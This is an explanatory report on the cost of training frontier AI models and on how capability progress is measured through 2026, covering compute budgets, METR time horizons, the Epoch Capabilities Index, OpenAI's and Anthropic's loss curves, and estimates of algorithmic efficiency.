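Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Around $2 billion went to answering users' requests and $5 billion to research and development, which covered experiments, failed runs and unreleased models as well as final training runs. GPT-4.5's final run would be 8% of the research and development compute at its estimated cost of $400 million, or 18% at the top of the estimate's range, $890 million. The final runs of OpenAI's other models from that period cost much less.

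This ratio of more than ten to one is higher than in Cottier's study, where the whole development of a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Part of the difference is that a company's yearly budget includes research for models it will release much later or never, but the gap is too large for that to be the only reason. By 2024 OpenAI was also developing video, speech and reasoning models, and it had to test each new method at several sizes before risking a large run on it.

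Reinforcement learning has also changed what a final run is. Its share of compute has grown quickly:

- **InstructGPT, 2022.** Human-feedback training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.
- **DeepSeek-R1, January 2025.** Reasoning training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3.
- **Grok 4, July 2025.** A chart that xAI showed at the launch put reinforcement learning at about the same compute as pretraining.
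- **DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025.** DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

Reinforcement learning may cost more in dollars than these shares suggest. The model has to write long answers one token at a time, and chips generating text usually run much further below their peak speed than chips doing pretraining. A FLOP of reinforcement learning can therefore take more chip time than a FLOP of pretraining.

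A developer can also build several models from the same base model, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Including the full pretraining cost in each model's total would count it three times, while including only the cost of new training would make o3 look very cheap. Cost per model was a more meaningful measure when each release had its own pretraining run.

Company accounts avoid this problem because they include all expenses. Epoch AI compared the expenses of three developers. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from documents they published for their stock-market listings in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of internal projections and are less certain.

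| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

All three companies spent more on compute to develop models than to run them for customers. Anthropic, which had by far the most revenue, spent 1.5 times as much on development as on serving users, while Z.ai spent 20 times as much. A company with few customers still has to pay for research if it wants to keep up.

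Better figures for Anthropic became available when it filed to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1*, October 26, 2026). It had $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third went to serving customers. If more than half went to research and development, that was at least about $4.5 billion in six months, more than the $4.1 billion reported for all of 2025.

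OpenAI's accounts are known only through the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. The Microsoft share is consistent with the $16 billion in cloud compute spending cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though payments to Microsoft can include other things, such as a share of revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

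Total compute spending has grown faster than the cost of a frontier training run. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year while total spending grows three- or fourfold, that run's share of the total falls by 20% to 40% a year.

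### Anthropic's compute disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws, made the same points on social media. The LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models "used considerably less" and reports McCandlish's clarification that the totals include post-training.

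At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, a run below 10^26 FLOP costs less than $140 million, which is under 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. The statement is therefore consistent with the accounts only if experiments, unreleased models and serving customers use nearly all of the company's compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it.

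The disclosure weakens cost estimates that start from guessed compute. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, shows how such a guess works. Its subject is Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line of models in 2026:

1. Late in 2025 a leading AI company had data centres with a total capacity of about 1 to 2 gigawatts. The commenter assumes that 300 megawatts of this went to one training run.
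2. That much power runs about 200,000 H100s, which can perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second at 8-bit precision.
3. Three months at 40% of peak speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

None of these inputs comes from Anthropic. If the company used half as many chips for half as long, the estimate would be a quarter as large. The estimate also depends on numerical precision, because an H100 performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Training in 8-bit would therefore double the FLOP count for the same chips, time and cost.

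Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind on LessWrong, revised his figures for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in reply to backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained them with 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit precision, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He now thinks the company may have used 16-bit precision and the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. This lowers his compute estimate by a factor of about four and his hardware estimate by a factor of two, so the implied cost falls by less than the FLOP count.

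"Most" allows exceptions, and those are likely to be the most expensive models. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, which share an underlying model, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5. The statement also doesn't cover Anthropic's unreleased models or any models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The totals also depend on whether Anthropic counts the computation larger models used to generate training text for smaller ones, as the European Commission would.

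Even with these gaps, the disclosure gives reason to doubt extrapolations of training compute. Epoch AI had projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would not be among them. If the compute used in the largest training run had grown 4.5-fold a year since GPT-4, it would have reached about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP by June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than 4% of that. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025, so the trend was least certain in the period that Kaplan described.

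### The billion-dollar forecast at the end of 2026

No developer has announced a model that cost $1 billion to train, and no well-supported outside estimate reaches that figure. Cottier and colleagues' forecast was for amortized cost by the start of 2027, so research spending does not count towards it. If it did, OpenAI would have passed the mark by 2024, when it spent $5 billion on research and development compute.

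Fable 5 is one candidate for the most expensive released model, but its cost is a matter of guesswork. In his reply, Nesov works with a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision, while the earlier calculation for Mythos gave 1.3 × 10^27 at 8-bit precision:

| Assumed training compute | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | 210 million | $420 million |
| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 8-bit | 430 million | $860 million |

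Extending the trend to June 2026 gives an amortized cost of about $690 million. Because rental prices normally exceed amortized costs, the lower guess would put Fable 5 clearly below the trend and the higher guess would put it fairly close. Kaplan's remark that outsiders tend to guess too high is a reason to prefer the lower guess.

xAI may be a better place to look for a billion-dollar run. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025, costs would need to grow only 1.6-fold a year to reach $1 billion by January 2027, well below the historical rate. OpenAI and Google have also released much stronger models since then without disclosing their compute. The forecast is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests that a company can compete at the frontier without fulfilling it.

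Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov expects the run to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, a quarter of what he predicted before Kaplan's disclosure. The run would cost about $2.1 billion on H100s at $2 an hour each, and less on the newer chips Anthropic is likely to use.

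## Capability measured on one scale from GPT-2 to 2026

No single benchmark can measure progress from GPT-2 to the models of 2026. The best MMLU scores had levelled off at just over 90% by 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the realistic maximum at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

Researchers therefore use three broader measures. Growth has sped up on all three, but not at the same time:

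| Measure | What it captures | Earliest OpenAI model | Estimated start of faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of software task that a model completes half the time | GPT-2 | 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined results on many benchmarks | GPT-3.5 | April 2024 |
| Pretraining loss | How well the base model predicts unseen text | GPT-3.5 | February 2026 |

### Time horizons

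METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The measure rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so very easy and very hard tasks fit on one scale.

The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people between two seconds and eight hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The shortest tasks include picking out a shell script from four file names, and the longest include speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting part of it to run on a graphics chip.

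According to a review of the study on emptysqua.re, METR timed people on the tasks and paid them extra for speed or success. People failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit and a generous token limit.

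For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%. With a horizon of one hour and an illustrative *b* of 0.6, the curve gives:

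| Task length | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so it is not reliable on one-hour tasks. These times are always how long a person takes to do the task, not how long the model works.

METR's estimates rise from seconds to hours:

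| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

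From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew about 3,500-fold, or nearly 12 doublings in 74 months. It doubled every 6.3 months on average, close to the seven months METR gave for the overall trend.

### Faster growth since 2024

METR's original report mentioned that horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. An update in January 2026 confirmed the change. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the seven-month trend. The growth from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 fits the faster rate, with the horizon increasing about sixfold in under ten months, or doubling about every 3.7 months.

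METR (2026) also changed the test, using a larger set of tasks and new software, and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A chart that runs from GPT-2 to 2026 therefore combines two versions of the measure. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, so the new tasks probably did not create the faster trend, although those margins were wide.

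Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the trend less than it affects the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but treated these times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had ignored, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

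The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The times for those tasks would then be shorter than an ordinary professional would need. Recent models, whose horizons depend on the harder tasks, would look weaker than they are compared with older models, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

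More basically, passing the tests may not mean that the work is good enough to use. METR asked open-source maintainers whether they would accept code that models had written for SWE-bench, and they rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Under this stricter standard, a 50-minute horizon falls to 8 minutes. *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that the acceptance rates fit a single step up in late 2024 better than steady growth, with no improvement since early 2025. But this argument relies on a handful of models, and METR's study, published by April 2026, includes none of the much stronger models released since. The study is better evidence that horizons overstate the usable work models can do than that progress stopped.

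### Why METR is running out of tasks

The tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours at most. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds more often than not on nearly all of them. The estimate of its horizon therefore depends on a few failures and on the assumption that the logistic curve keeps the same shape beyond the longest tasks.

The margins of error had already become very wide. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, discusses the estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR's 95% range ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. On the seven-month trend, a tenfold increase takes about two years, so a single estimate is too imprecise to establish whether a model is ahead of the trend or behind it.

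Longer tasks are expensive to add. To time ten people on a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for up to 400 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity.

In November 2026 METR turned to a second measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

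Extrapolations of the trend have also become less certain. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Models would reach that length in spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.5 months, or in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven. METR could not confirm either result with its present tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average of benchmark scores would not work for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. The benchmarks that challenged GPT-3.5 are too easy for GPT-5, and a model tested only on hard benchmarks would get an unfairly low average.

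*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each benchmark has its own logistic curve:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Software finds the values that best fit all the known results at once.

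Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and *a* is 1 for both. Model X scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, and both scores correspond to a capability of 2. Model Y took only the hard test and scored 73%, so its capability is 4 on the same scale. The formula predicts that Y would have scored 98% on the easy test. Model X links the two tests because it took both. The scale would be unreliable without enough models that have taken both old and new benchmarks.

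Epoch AI sets the size of a point by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the difference between those two models. Percentage differences between scores are not meaningful, so a model at 150 should not be read as 15% more capable than one at 130.

Epoch AI lists the models that set new records:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
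| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |

The margins of error are about two or three points in each direction, so consecutive records are often indistinguishable and only the longer trend is informative. The record rose by about 13 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Models* gives 166 for an OpenAI model released on September 3, 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year since GPT-5.4 Pro. The difference between the two rates is well within the uncertainty.

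Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* gives a higher best score of 173. If a model released in November holds that record, the top score on the index rose 7 points in a little over two months, several times the usual rate. One record over so short a period is weak evidence of a lasting change.

### GPT-5 and the size of a generation

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4, as GPT-4 was over GPT-3, although many users found GPT-5 the smaller advance. It compared each pair of models on benchmarks suited to the period. Different benchmarks are necessary because GPT-4 left little room for improvement on older ones such as MMLU.

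Measured by time horizon, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was proportionally almost as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took less time. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the horizon grew 33-fold in 34 months, from about 9 seconds to 5 minutes. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it grew 36-fold in 29 months, from 5 minutes to about 3 hours.

The most likely reason for the disappointment is that OpenAI had already released much of the improvement over GPT-4 in GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-5 scored only 3 points higher on the ECI than o3, which had been available for less than four months. Someone who had last used GPT-4 would have noticed a far larger difference.

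### One change of pace or several

Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The gap may result from the statistical method, which fits two connected straight lines to the record scores. If scores jump suddenly, the lines fit best when the bend comes somewhat before the jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more thoroughly, on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and one based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. To avoid favouring curves that only fit past data, they fitted each curve to the earlier models,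 used it to predict results for the next six months, then repeated this with one more model included.

A single straight line since 2023 predicted progress poorly on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted it best, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data show that progress sped up, but not whether the pace rose once and stayed higher or kept rising.

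WeirdML showed no acceleration, and one straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not emphasised. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that show growth speeding up are not independent, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Faster growth in these fields may not extend to work that is harder to check.

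Company-level data suggest that each company's progress sped up once, about twofold, rather than the industry speeding up fourfold. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, observes that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, which then held most of the records. Growth in Anthropic's scores did not accelerate that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic has since caught up.

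Some observers attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research. The simpler explanation, according to nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited agents with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much. Anthropic's rate of capability growth should stay roughly constant if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, and keep increasing if coding agents did.

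### OpenAI's loss curve

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. They describe only the base model, so reinforcement learning does not affect them. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of the values, to which the table adds the corresponding perplexities and GPT-4.5:

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity |
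|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

These perplexities are low because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than prose. The last row is a forecast, and OpenAI chose the range after seeing which abilities had appeared at earlier values. No established theory connects a particular loss with a particular ability.

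Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two connected lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the choice of fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

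The slow line before 2026 covers two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 in about a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that it then hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from GPT-4.5. The pace of 2026 is about twice as fast as that of the first period, rather than seven times as fast.

Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, each token would carry more information, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's tokens. That error would be larger than the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. The 2024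 change in tokenization cannot by itself explain a sharp fall in 2026.

### Explanations for the fall in 2026

The most detailed explanation is that OpenAI released several years of delayed pretraining work at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model code-named Spud brought together two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years before Spud, with GPT-4.5 as a partial exception.

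On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, added the accumulated improvements and then used its increased computing capacity. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for another run.

At METR's fitted rate, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. Two years of progress at the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would lower it by 0.16, so a two-year backlog could also account for the full size of the fall, although some of the improvement may well have other causes.

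Help from AI is another possible explanation. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex contributed to insights about pretraining. OpenAI also said that the share of two- to four-hour tasks its agents completed independently rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Most of that increase came after the break, so AI assistance better explains why progress continued late in the year than why it started. Pachocki expects a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027.

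The curve alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Spending would explain the acceleration if the losses lay on the line expected from larger runs, but if they were lower, better methods or data must have contributed.

### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reservations

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up. The companies test on different data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

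Both curves were published as part of a debate about safety. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wait at each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He has reservations about using it as a limit, because large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly increased capability while barely changing loss.

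*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two practical problems with a limit on loss. The limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, the ECI at a given loss rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar for code, web pages and other test text. If this result holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. An ECI that would otherwise rise 15 points a year would still rise about 8. Ivanov is unsure that the result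 transfers, particularly because companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever the limit did not cover.

### Why loss broke its trend and the indexes did not

Loss fell sharply in 2026, but METR found no matching break in capability scores, either in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI. A break would be expected if a lower loss makes a model more capable. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short research note on December 5, 2026.

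Capability seems to depend both on the quality of the base model and on how well the finished model uses many output tokens. Loss measures only the base model's quality, because it is calculated one prediction at a time. The ECI and the MCI reflect both, because models can write long chains of reasoning when they are tested. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 indicates. In 2026, the base model improved quickly instead. If gains from better use of tokens slowed at the same time, the combined score could keep rising at a steady pace.

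METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports. It requires one source of progress to have weakened at about the time the other strengthened, which would be a coincidence. But the two changes may be connected, because companies have limited staff and compute, and OpenAI may have moved both back to pretraining.

However, simply adding the two sources together does not fit the numbers. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year, but the index has actually risen by about 15. So either a lower loss helps a model much less when it already reasons at length, or the loss curve overstates the improvement in pretraining. Scoring models that have to answer immediately would be a useful test. If METR's explanation is right, those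 scores should have jumped in 2026.

### Whether test-time spending buys the gains

Another objection to both time horizons and the ECI is that they allow a model to use a great deal of computation on each task, so scores could rise just because companies spend more per answer, as OpenAI did with o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1. Ord has argued that the cost of using the best models is growing exponentially, and that some already cost nearly as much per hour as a person. If so, models might be able to do a job long before it made financial sense to use them, and progress would slow when buyers refused to pay more.

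Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, takes the opposite view in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. A rising cost per task is not enough to support the objection, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. The relevant measure is the cost per hour of human work the model replaces. One commenter on the post therefore proposes checking whether costs double faster than time horizons do.

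If horizons double every 3.5 months, the comparison works out as follows:

| Cost per task doubles every | Cost per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|
| 7 months | Halves every 7 months |
| 3.5 months | Stays the same |
| 2 months | Doubles every 4.7 months |

The cost per task would have to grow more than tenfold a year before models became more expensive relative to people. If it grew fivefold a year, companies would pay more per task, but the cost of an hour's worth of work would fall by about half each year. The cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle fell steeply between o3-preview and GPT-5.2, although that is only one benchmark.

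Ord's objection is stronger as a warning that some of the faster growth since 2024 may be temporary. Developers gained capability partly by moving from answers of a few hundred tokens to chains of tens of thousands, about a hundred times as much text. Another increase of that size would be much harder to afford at the same price per token. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so longer answers could not have produced the 2026 fall in pretraining loss.

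## Why a given capability gets cheaper while the largest models cost more

A model of a given ability becomes cheaper to train every year because developers find better methods and data, and because chips improve. The largest models still cost more because developers use most of these savings to build stronger models. Researchers disagree about how fast methods improve and about whether better methods or higher spending explains more of the progress since GPT-2.

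### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the size of a training run with the quality of the methods behind it:

Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency against the methods of a reference year. If this year's methods reach a given score with a sixth of the compute that last year's methods needed, efficiency has risen sixfold. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then achieves what would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP with last year's methods. Researchers usually call such gains algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this a bit of a misnomer, because the term covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

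Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million in year 0. Spending on the largest run then grows 2.4 times a year, as in Cottier's trend, while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year. If chip prices stay the same, the costs develop as follows:

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Cost of matching the year 0 model | Effective compute of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
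| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1 |
| 1 | $240 million | $16.7 million | 14 |
| 2 | $576 million | $2.8 million | 207 |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | $0.5 million | about 3,000 |

After three years, the largest run costs 14 times as much as at the start, while matching the original model costs less than half a percent of the original price. Cheaper computation widens the gap. If a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, then each year the cost of matching the original model falls about ninefold and the effective compute of the largest run grows about 21-fold.

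### Progress measured by loss, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate of progress from 231 models that span the years 2012 to 2023. They collected the models' perplexities on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They then adapted the Chinchilla formula for loss so that parameters and data count for more in later models:

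Loss = (*A* / *N*^α) × e^(−*a* × years) + (*B* / *D*^β) × e^(−*b* × years)

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and years are counted from a reference date. The constants *a* and *b* measure how quickly the two penalties shrink when model size and data stay the same. The team left out the loss that no model can remove because it could not estimate that value well from its data.

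The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The transformer, the network design that the GPT models use, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. In a second calculation, which averages each factor's contribution to the prediction, larger models and datasets account for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

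Ho and colleagues advise caution about the total because no comparison within their data shows a gain close to 22,000 times. Larger training runs and better methods also tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out human feedback and training in reasoning.

### Progress measured by benchmarks

A second study with the same lead author measured efficiency by what finished models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its Capabilities Index. The team then related capability to training compute:

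Capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is what a developer gains from more compute when methods stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, the team needed models that differed in size but not in recipe. It had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and their average was 0.168. With *k* fixed at that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore:

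e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of *k*. The Llama 2 models imply a gain of about 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20 times. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The team also tracked the models with the most efficient methods of their time, instead of the most capable models, and estimated a gain of about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

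The same scale gives a rough estimate of what GPT-5 would have cost without better methods. Going from GPT-4's capability of 1.60 to GPT-5's 2.65 with GPT-4's methods would take e^(1.05 / 0.168), or about 520 times GPT-4's compute. At GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million, that comes to more than $20 billion. At sixfold yearly progress, better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 76 over the 29 months between the two models, leaving only a sevenfold increase. A slightly different *k* would change these numbers a great deal, but they show why developers can keep improving their models with budgets that grow only a few-fold each year.

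The 2025 estimate may be higher than the 2024 one partly because benchmark scores include gains from post-training. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests a rate of about 4.5 times a year when gains from reinforcement learning and better data are included. Its guess is that progress measured by loss alone had fallen somewhat below 3 times a year as companies focused less on it.

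Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly other models catch up with a leader. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

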